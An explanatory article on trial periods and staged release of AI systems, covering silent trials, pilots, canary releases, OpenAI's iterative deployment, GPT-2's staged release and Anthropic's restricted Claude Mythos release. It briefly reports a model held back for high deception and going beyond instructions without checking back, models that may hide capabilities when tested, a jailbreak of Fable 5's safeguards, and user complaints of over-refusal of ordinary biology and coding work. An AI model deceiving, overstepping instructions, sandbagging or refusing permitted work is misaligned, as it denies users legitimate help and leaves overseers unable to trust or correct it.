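# Trial periods and staged deployment of AI systems before full release

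## What a trial period is and what forms it takes

A trial period is a limited time in which people use or observe an AI system under set conditions before deciding whether to release it fully. Hospitals run trials of software that reads scans, and software companies run trials of new product versions. Regulators supervise some of these trials.

The practice exists because tests on stored data are an imperfect guide to live behaviour. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) gives this as the reason for releasing models in steps. It cites an interview study by Shankar and colleagues whose title expresses the practitioners' view: "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production" ("production" means live use). AI systems also fail less visibly than ordinary software. Drawing on work at Microsoft, Burns (2025) explained in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout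 of AI Models* that it is rarely clear whether a new model works or is broken. It makes some answers better and others worse, so engineers must measure many cases to tell whether it is better overall.

### Two meanings of "sandbox"

In computing, a sandbox is a place where software can run without affecting anything else. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, calls it "a restricted, controlled execution environment". AI testers routinely use sandboxes. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* describes how they work in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. When a model under test issues a command to run a program, the command runs inside an isolated container, which by default has no network access.

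The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines a regulatory sandbox as a "controlled framework" in which an authority lets a company develop and test an innovative system for a limited time, under supervision and according to an agreed plan (European Commission, *Article 3*). The testing may take place in real-world conditions, so a system in a sandbox can affect real customers. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, traces the idea to British regulation of financial technology in 2016.

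Some writers use "sandbox" more broadly. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, but its definition covers any "controlled learning environment" with set conditions, timeframes and safeguards. It does not require a regulator, so the figure is not a count of regulatory sandboxes as the AI Act defines them.

### The forms of trial, in order of exposure

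The main forms differ in how many people a wrong output can reach. Several of them can take place inside a regulatory sandbox, so a sandbox is not a separate form.

| Form | Who is exposed | Do outputs take effect? | What it can measure | What it cannot measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Nobody: the cases are stored or invented | No | Accuracy on cases with known answers | Behaviour on live data, effects on users |
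| Silent trial (shadow mode) | Nobody acts on the outputs, but the system handles live people's data | No: the system only records them | Accuracy on new cases, missing data, breakdowns, delays | Time saved, changes in what staff decide |
| Pilot | A limited group of users and the people they serve | Yes | Ease of use, cost, staff time, over-trust | How much of a change the system caused, unless there is a comparison group |
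| Randomised trial | Whoever chance assigns to the system | Yes | The difference the system makes to a chosen outcome | Rare or slow effects, later versions of the system |
| Canary release | A small share of live traffic, then more | Yes | Whether a new version does worse than the old one | Slow harms, whether the system is worth having at all |
| Staged release | One group after another, up to everyone | Yes | Problems that appear only with more users or different ones | Effects on groups still waiting |

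Few programmes use every form, and the order varies by field. For heart-rhythm drugs, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes two rounds of testing on stored data, a silent stage, an early study with clinicians, a randomised trial and then surveillance after deployment. For AI that controls machinery or networks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts simulator stress tests before shadow mode, followed by either a canary or an A/B test. An A/B test routes a fraction of users to the new version and compares results. If those users are chosen at random, it is a randomised trial.

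### One tool through every stage

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 household claims a week. Handlers read each claim and queue it for either quick payment or investigation. They choose correctly 92% of the time, judged by how the claims eventually settle. Sorting the claims and correcting mistakes takes 4.2 minutes of staff time per claim. The insurer is considering a tool to do the sorting.

The trial begins with an offline test on 5,000 closed claims that the developers did not use to build the tool. The test measures the share of claims the tool sends to the right queue. The exit criterion (the result, fixed in advance, that decides how a trial ends) is 92%, which is what the claims handlers score themselves. If the tool scores lower, it goes back to its developers.

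Even a good score here deserves some suspicion, because the recorded answers may be wrong. If a fraudulent claim was paid quickly last year, nobody investigated it, and the file records it as honest. Pathologists have a related problem, since experts often disagree about a slide. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using a consensus of several experts, further laboratory tests or patients' later outcomes as the standard. Closed files also include information added later, such as a repair estimate that does not exist on the morning the claim arrives. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) warn in *STEP* about models that depend on data that looks available in hindsight but is missing when the model has to answer.

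A silent trial exposes that kind of fault. For six weeks the tool sorts every incoming claim and a database stores its answers, while the handlers work as before without seeing them. Nobody changes the tool during the trial, a condition that Campanella and colleagues include in their definition. The insurer again measures the share of claims sorted correctly, but now counts a late or missing answer as wrong, and the tool must still reach 92%.

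*The silent trial* reports that the AUC of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50 at this stage. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.50 is no better than a coin toss. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After corrections, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. The failure harmed no patient because no clinician had seen the predictions.

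Silent trials can also be used to choose risk thresholds and check whether the system fits the local workflow, according to McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent evaluation in Britain's National Health Service that hid the AI's findings from radiologists and later informed the system's settings and safety documents. But because staff don't use the tool's output during a silent trial, the tool cannot save them time, and *High Time for Pathology AI* states that silent deployment cannot directly show whether a tool reduces workload or speeds up reporting.

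The insurer needs a pilot for that. For two months, ten handlers in one office see the tool's choice and may overrule it. The insurer measures staff minutes per claim, including corrections. It adopts the tool at 3.5 minutes or less, stops above 4.2, and in between changes the tool and repeats the pilot. Pilots in heart medicine similarly cover impact, feasibility, cost and risk, according to *Prospective Human Validation of Artificial Intelligence Interventions in Cardiology*. A pilot is the first stage at which human reactions affect the results. *TRIAGE* lists alert fatigue, overloaded workflows and automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) as harms that can cancel out good accuracy. If the tool is not yet on the market, a pilot in the EU may also count as "testing in real-world conditions" under the AI Act, which has separate rules for such testing.

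Ten handlers in one office may be unusually keen or unusually good, and a randomised trial avoids this problem. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* explains that chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the system, so evaluators can attribute a difference in results to the system. Organisations can randomise who gets access, when they get it, or who receives encouragement to use it. The insurer randomises timing. Half its offices, drawn by lot, get the tool in March and the rest in September. It measures days from filing to settlement, and releases the tool if the March offices settle claims at least one day sooner on average by the end of August. A statistical calculation determines how many offices the trial needs. The guidance also raises the question of how stable the system will be, which is a difficulty for developers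 who want to improve it every week.

Once the tool is in general use, its supplier sends a new version. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that such an update can alter behaviour with no visible change in the software around it. The usual precaution is a canary release, in which only a small share of traffic goes to the new version at first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending it 5–10% of traffic for 24–48 hours and restoring the old version immediately if the measurements drop. That suits a busy website, but 5% of this insurer's claims over two days is only about 14, so the insurer sends 10% for four weeks, or 400 claims. It measures how often handlers move a claim to the other queue, and restores the old version if the rate is more than five percentage points higher with the new one.

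The old version handles the other 90% throughout, as in the canary that *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes, which gives the insurer a live comparison. But the data may shift while the comparison runs, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out. If a storm fills those four weeks with roof claims, the insurer learns mostly how the two versions handle roof claims. Returning to the old version can also be difficult, because the old model may need the old data definitions. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* therefore treats the whole configuration as the thing to restore.

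A staged release is divided by groups of users or kinds of access, rather than by share of traffic as in a canary, and it usually moves more slowly. *Continuous Deployment for RAI*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes releasing a system first to one sub-group of users to reduce ethical risk. The insurer opens the tool to household claims, then vehicle claims, then a partner company's claims. It adds the next group only after two consecutive months, each with no more than three upheld complaints per 1,000 claims. Developers of large AI models also stage releases by model size, starting with smaller models.

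### What separates a trial from an early launch

The insurer could pilot the tool in one office for two months and learn almost nothing. Three things prevent this, and all must be in place before the pilot starts.

One is a baseline, or what would have happened without the system. Evaluators call this the counterfactual and have to estimate it because nobody can observe it. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Test and Learn Annex* describes the standard method, which is to compare results with those of a group or period that the change did not affect. Suppose the pilot office settled claims in nine days before the tool arrived and in seven afterwards. The storm season ended in the same weeks, and offices without the tool went from 9 days to 7.4, so the tool accounts for only about 0.4 days of the pilot office's two-day gain. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* calls a plain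 before-and-after comparison a weak estimate for this reason, particularly with a single measurement on each side. Evaluators also need to describe the old procedure while it is still in use, and the *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* calls for a precise record of it before launch.

A trial also needs a main measure chosen in advance. An insurer that tracks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of looking better by luck, has a 64% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it picks its measure afterwards, it will probably find one that seems to have improved. Medical researchers guard against this by choosing a primary endpoint, the one outcome they use to judge whether the treatment worked, and *AI as an intervention* asks evaluators to justify any secondary outcome in relation to it.

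The last is a stopping rule, which sets when the trial ends and what level of harm would lead staff to switch the system off early. The exit criterion then determines what happens next. Without a stopping rule, enthusiasts can extend a disappointing pilot until it has a good month. A stopping rule also means that the trial ends unless the results justify continuing, whereas an early launch continues unless somebody objects.

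### Performance and efficiency

The European Commission's text of the AI Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". In use, this includes accuracy, reliability and the effect on outcomes. The ISO standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines efficiency as "resources used in relation to the results achieved" and lists time, human effort, costs and materials as typical resources. For an AI system, the resources counted should include the work of checking its outputs and correcting its mistakes.

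The two can move in opposite directions. Here is one week of 1,000 claims at the insurer, if each claim in the wrong queue takes 15 minutes to put right:

| Way of working | Right queue first time | Minutes spent sorting | Minutes spent correcting | Staff minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers alone | 920 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 4.2 |
| Tool, with handlers checking every answer | 960 | 4,000 | 600 | 4.6 |
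| Tool, with no checks | 880 | 500 | 1,800 | 2.3 |

When handlers check all of the tool's answers, performance rises but efficiency falls, because they read both the claim and the answer. The insurer would then stop under the pilot's exit criterion. Without checks, the tool saves nearly half the staff time but sends 40 more claims a week to the wrong queue.

Which arrangement is better depends on how long a misplaced claim takes to correct. If it takes more than 25 minutes, the checked tool beats the handlers on efficiency as well as performance. If it takes more than 62.5 minutes, the unchecked tool does worse than the handlers on both. A pilot that timed only the sorting would favour the unchecked tool however long corrections took.

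## Test before release, or release and learn

An insurer with a claims-sorting tool can test it first, because its claims handlers already do the job well and a few months' delay takes up only some staff time. The developer of a new general-purpose model may lose customers to a rival during a similar delay. It may also doubt that a small trial would show what millions of people will do with the model. Some developers therefore argue for releasing a system, watching how people use it and correcting the faults. Their critics want to find harms while few people are using the system.

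### Finding harm while few people face it

The critics can draw on an argument much older than today's AI. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

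Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed the design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Those effects are now clear, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

A trial period is an attempt to learn something about how an AI system works in practice before losing the ability to change or withdraw it. A company piloting a tool that sorts claims can go back to sorting them by hand within days, but it loses that option once it has closed its old claims department and connected the tool to its payment system.

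The dilemma can also be used to argue for wide release. The technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) quotes a blunter version, in which Collingridge said that no one can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, adds that the effects become evident only as people deploy the technology widely and build it into social and economic life. If the worst effects appear only at that scale, a small trial, such as a pilot with ten users, will miss them.

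Collingridge's own answer was to stop relying on prediction and make decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little expense. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his remedies, such as keeping several technical options open. An insurer that leaves 90% of its claims with the old version of a tool while it tries the new one is following Collingridge's advice.

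Croy objects that keeping a system easy to correct requires paying for monitoring. A developer who cannot predict what will go wrong cannot tell how much monitoring to buy, and the mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial. When time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS or a race to market, Croy thinks it can be just as reasonable to give up some flexibility. The objection is weaker against a trial that ends on a set date, because the organisers can budget for the trial and it helps them predict what will go wrong.

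Medicine tests drugs in phases, which is the most developed system for limiting exposure. In a 2025 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Jacqueline You and colleagues adapted these phases to hospital AI, as Anbil and Khot (2026) describe in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*.

| Phase | Drug trial | AI system in a hospital | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | A small group of people | Offline tests on past records, or a silent trial | A language model searches old notes for patients who could join a clinical trial |
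| 2. Efficacy | Hundreds of people; researchers look for benefit and side effects | Live data under ideal conditions, with few staff or none seeing the outputs | A model predicts emergency admissions, and staff do not see the predictions |
| 3. Effectiveness | Larger groups; researchers compare the drug with usual treatment | Use in several clinics; evaluators compare the results with usual care | Software drafts notes from consultations, and evaluators compare them with notes that clinicians wrote |
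| 4. Monitoring | Surveillance of thousands of people after launch | Continuing checks for errors, bias and changes in the data | Staff who override an alert record why, and the hospital reviews the alert |

Phase 3 is separate from phase 2 because a tool can work well when a keen project team looks after it and then fail on an ordinary ward.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, warns that writers often cite studies of very different designs as though they all supported the same claims. To prevent this, *Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery* sorts heart-medicine tools into three levels: those with results on historical data only, those that have run silently, and those in actual use with measurable effects. A hospital that buys a tool because of its score on stored records is relying on phase 1 evidence. Anbil and Khot note that hospitals in the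 United States can deploy models they build themselves without certification from the Food and Drug Administration, so these tools may not need even that evidence.

Some researchers want similar trials outside hospitals. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, raises concerns about chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs. It calls for real-world trials of mental-health effects with a gradual rollout, "as in clinical trials".

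The comparison with drugs has a weak point, however. A drug has a stated use and a dose, but people ask the same chatbot for homework help, legal advice and companionship, so nobody can list in advance everything a trial should check.

### Learning from use

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, makes this difficulty central to its case for what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases increasingly capable systems and uses what it learns from each to build the next. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company describes a whole phase of its history as one of iterative deployment.

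OpenAI set out the reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). It wanted to avoid having only "one shot to get it right" with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", so it proposed to gain experience with weaker systems first. It also said that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far, which made planning without feedback very difficult. In *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023), it added that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that even extensive testing could not reveal all the ways people would use or abuse its products.

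In the same April statement, OpenAI reported that it had worked on the safety of its GPT-4 model for more than six months between the end of training and public release, so it was not proposing to skip testing. It also said that it gave a gradually broadening group of people access to new systems. It disagrees with supporters of the phased model about where the serious faults show up.

Arithmetic partly supports OpenAI. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. A pilot of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of producing it at all, while a service with ten million conversations a day produces it about 100 times daily. But somebody still has to notice the fault, and until then it affects about 100 more people every day.

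Delaying a release also keeps the system from people it would have helped. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a fuller statement from early 2025, OpenAI gives this as one reason for iterative deployment, along with learning more about misuse and giving society time to adapt. The company once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with great caution and at first withheld GPT-2. It now expects a series of steps. On this view, if each system resembles the one before, experience with the current one helps make the next one safe, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

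The argument is only as strong as the resemblance between earlier and later models. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A precaution against an unlikely harm will also usually look unnecessary afterwards. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi objected to treating the caution over GPT-2 as foolish without understanding exactly why it was a mistake.

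MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, rejects learning from release where the possible harm is human extinction, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. It argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if the chance of extinction is substantial, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained instead about the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported his view that the statement tips the company towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A drug developer has to show in trials that its product is safe enough, whereas the rule Brundage describes leaves somebody else to show that an AI system is dangerous, probably with less access to it than the developer has.

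Competition gives developers another reason not to wait. A company that holds back a model on its own loses customers, and if a rival releases something similar, the public faces the harm anyway. OpenAI said in April 2023 that safety work might sometimes need longer than the six months spent on GPT-4, and called for effective global governance "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". In its 2025 statement, OpenAI extended this concern to states, saying that it expects access to AGI to determine economic success and sees a risk that authoritarian governments will pull ahead of democratic ones.

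None of this makes an untested system safer, and an early release can speed up the race. In 2023 OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment that could lead it to change its plans. Competition is at least as good an argument for a rule that binds every developer, because developers would then lose less by waiting.

### OpenAI's practice in 2026

OpenAI believes in learning from release, but it also sets conditions for it. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

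In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal trial of a model that could work alone for long periods. While a limited group used it under monitoring, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-release tests had not detected. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, improved the safeguards and then restored limited access. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company counts the episode as support for iterative deployment. The episode supports phased release just as much, because although offline tests missed the faults, as OpenAI had long said they would, a small monitored pilot found them without a public release.

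Two months later OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns and that its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. According to Ray, the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

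OpenAI also slowed its training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it reported that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. In *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, eWeek puts the extra computing from such caution at 20% during development and expects customers to wait longer between releases.

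By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three stages: research in sandboxes, monitored internal deployment, and external deployment. The order resembles a drug trial's, but a drug company cannot approve its own drug. According to the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group at OpenAI recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, with oversight from a board committee.

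### What a trial is worth

A short calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a new system has a 0.8 probability of being good, in which case releasing it is worth 100, and a 0.2 probability of being bad, in which case releasing it loses 300. The units could be thousands of pounds or any other measure of both benefit and harm. Immediate release is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average.

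Now add a trial that catches a bad system 70% of the time and wrongly stops a good one 10% of the time. Before any cost of delay, the trial adds:

0.2 × 0.7 × 300 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 42 − 8 = 34

The trial prevents 42 units of harm but loses 8 units of benefit when it stops a good system, so it is worthwhile if the loss from delay is less than 34 units.

How long a trial is worth running depends on how soon the system becomes obsolete. If a good system earns its 100 evenly over 20 months before something better replaces it, each month of delay costs 5. That money is lost only if the system is good and passes the trial, which has a probability of 0.72, so the average cost is 3.6 a month. A trial is then worth running for up to nine months. If the replacement arrives after five months instead, the average cost rises to 14.4 a month, and the trial has to finish in a little over two months.

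A trial may not be worth holding if the developer can withdraw a bad system quickly. Suppose fast withdrawal cuts the loss from a bad system from 300 to 40. The trial then prevents only 0.2 × 0.7 × 40 = 5.6 of harm and still forfeits 8 of benefit, so it is not worth holding even if it causes no delay. Its result should not change the decision, because the developer would do better to release the system even if it fails. About 36% of the systems that fail are good, and the gain from releasing those outweighs the loss from the rest.

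The same sums for larger losses, still ignoring delay, give a wider picture:

| Loss if the system is bad | Value of immediate release | Value of a trial, then release if it passes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 72 | 69.6 | Release at once |
| 300 | 20 | 54 | Hold the trial |
| 1,000 | −120 | 12 | Hold the trial |
| 3,000 | −520 | −108 | Do not release |

OpenAI's general case for iterative deployment fits the top row, where mistakes do little harm and developers can learn from them. Supporters of phased testing have the middle rows in mind. MIRI's argument fits the bottom row, where release is too risky even after a pass, because about 8% of the systems that pass this trial are bad. With these probabilities, the trial is worth holding only for losses between about 57 and 1,200.

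Collingridge would have distrusted this kind of calculation, because he thought that people who choose a new technology act in ignorance, with no probabilities worth using. Croy replies that most technologies are not so new, and that people can make somewhat reliable predictions about them. Rough estimates are often enough here. If the loss is 300 and delay does no harm, the trial is worth running as long as it catches more than about 13% of bad systems, so a developer doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 50% or 70%.

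### Reversibility, detection and delay

The dispute therefore depends on how reversible the harm is, how much a trial detects, and what is lost by delaying release. People who agree on all three should usually agree on whether to hold a trial, whatever they think of AI in general.

Reversibility depends partly on the form of release. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot get them back. Bengio and colleagues describe the risks of such a release as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", and say that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. The same model could therefore belong near the top of the table as an online service and much lower down as a download. OpenAI accepts a version of this point, saying that if future models pose unacceptable risks, it may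 restrict access to trusted users or release tools that the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

Even for an online service, quick withdrawal helps only if somebody notices the harm quickly. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions may cause a scandal in a day, but one that slowly makes lonely users more dependent on it could run for years before anyone measured the effect. By then, many people might object to losing it. For slow harms like this, a loss of 40 is too low an estimate.

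OpenAI's doubts about how well laboratory tests detect bad systems have merit. If a trial catches only 10% of bad systems, it prevents 0.2 × 0.1 × 300 = 6 units of harm, less than the 8 units of benefit it forfeits. Detection may also get harder as models improve. Bengio and colleagues want tests that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested and may hide what it can do. But when a test is weak, a developer can add a small pilot instead of going straight to public release. If an offline test catches 40% of bad systems and a pilot catches half of the rest, together they catch 70%. In OpenAI's internal trial in July 2026, limited use revealed what earlier tests had missed.

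Whether a trial is worth the delay depends partly on whose gains and losses are counted. The figure of 34 includes everyone's. Suppose instead that the developer keeps the whole benefit of a good system but bears only a third of the harm from a bad one, a loss of 100. The trial is then worth 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 − 8 = 6 to the developer. It would skip the trial if it expected to lose more than 6 from the delay, even where the public would gain from waiting. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that fears losing customers to a rival counts those lost sales as a loss from delay, even though the customers still get a product.

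## Releasing to selected users first

In a staged release, developers widen access as the evidence improves. This is a middle course between long private testing and immediate release to everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released models this way.

In the earlier calculation, a bad system does 300 units of harm once everyone has it. Suppose the first group accounts for 5% of eventual use and harm rises in proportion to use. If the developer spots the fault while only that group has the system, it does 15 units of harm instead of 300.

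Harm does not always rise in proportion to the number of users, though. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does more damage as more people consult it, but with a model that can break into computer systems, one criminal may do most of the damage. The developer of such a model cares more about who is in the first group than about how large it is. It may also want to give those who must defend against the model time to prepare. Both concerns applied to GPT-2 in 2019 and to Claude Mythos in 2026.

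### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a language model that continued any text a user typed. The company published only a small version that February because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It released four sizes of the model over nine months, with size measured by the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

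| Date | Parameters | What OpenAI published or shared alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May 2019 | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help researchers build detectors; private access to the larger models for partners |
| August 2019 | 774 million | A first report on social effects; a template agreement for sharing unreleased models |
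| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | An updated report; the code of a detector |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would build their own models, what misuse it had seen and how much demand there was for good uses. It gave no threshold for any of these factors at which it would have stopped the next step, so the scheme had no exit criterion in the sense used here.

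Four outside institutions studied the larger models before the public had them. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people hand-picked news stories that GPT-2 had written. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group judged the stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A follow-up study compared model sizes without hand-picking the stories. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters changed credibility less than the previous increase in size had. This was probably the most useful finding for OpenAI's decision, because it suggested that the last release would add less risk than the one before.

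Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and each copy quickly picked up the ideology of its collection. OpenAI monitored websites and forums known for disinformation and saw people discussing misuse, but found no sign that they were carrying it out. The discussion had declined by May, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed it to press coverage of OpenAI's announcement. They warned that such monitoring would miss skilled groups, such as those working for governments.

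OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy, but the company had said in August that a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9%. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post, it catches 95 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flags 495 that people wrote. OpenAI released the full model anyway, citing the minimal evidence of misuse and the benefits it had seen from the smaller versions.

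*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the strategy caused some debate at the time and that others still recommend it. One criticism is that OpenAI overstated the danger. OpenAI's monitoring for misuse gives this some support, but it covered the smaller models while the largest was still private. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published all four models in February.

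Another criticism is that others could copy the model anyway. OpenAI conceded this from the start and hoped only to limit who did so first. By August, six months after the announcement, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but it knew of no public release of a full-size model. The delay lasted that long because the other groups chose to cooperate, which they might not have done for a more valuable model. A student in Munich built a copy and decided not to publish it after talking to researchers, but students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

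### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had stronger evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the company's tests, an earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Willison (2026) quotes these results in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

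Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits.

Willison pointed out that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity, but he thought the caution was justified. He had traced one of the reported flaws, in the OpenBSD operating system, and confirmed that the code around it was about 27 years old. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the scheme "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

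On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

Fable 5 was the same model as the new Mythos 5, with safeguards added. *Behold Mythos!* explains that separate programs, called classifiers, flagged requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Fable then either refused to answer or passed the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had no such classifiers, and Anthropic kept it for selected partners. Anthropic was now offering two versions at once and deciding who could have the less restricted one, rather than moving a single model from a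 small group to a large one.

### What interrupted access to Mythos 5

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer the same day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

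The government did not explain its concern in the letter. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information on how to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

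The fault, if it was one, was therefore in the public version. But the order covered both versions, so the vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 too. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. Four days later it lifted all the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Some users then complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding work.

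Anthropic has since kept the two versions separate. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 was for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme that vetted security professionals, creating three tiers of access. The November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply for the Mythos version through verification programmes. In seven months, Anthropic has widened access to Mythos from an invited group to anyone who can pass its checks, but has not opened it to the public.

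### Whether defenders used the time

Mythos made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

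Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers often maintain these projects. Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. By late May, people had checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real but only 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

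Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number. Security researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before they publish a flaw, and most of that period remained. Some fixes had probably gone uncounted. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The delay ended before the fixes were complete. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after Mythos Preview. At that point, a flaw that a partner had found on the first day would still have had almost four weeks left of its 90 days. From June, protection depended mainly on Fable's safeguards.

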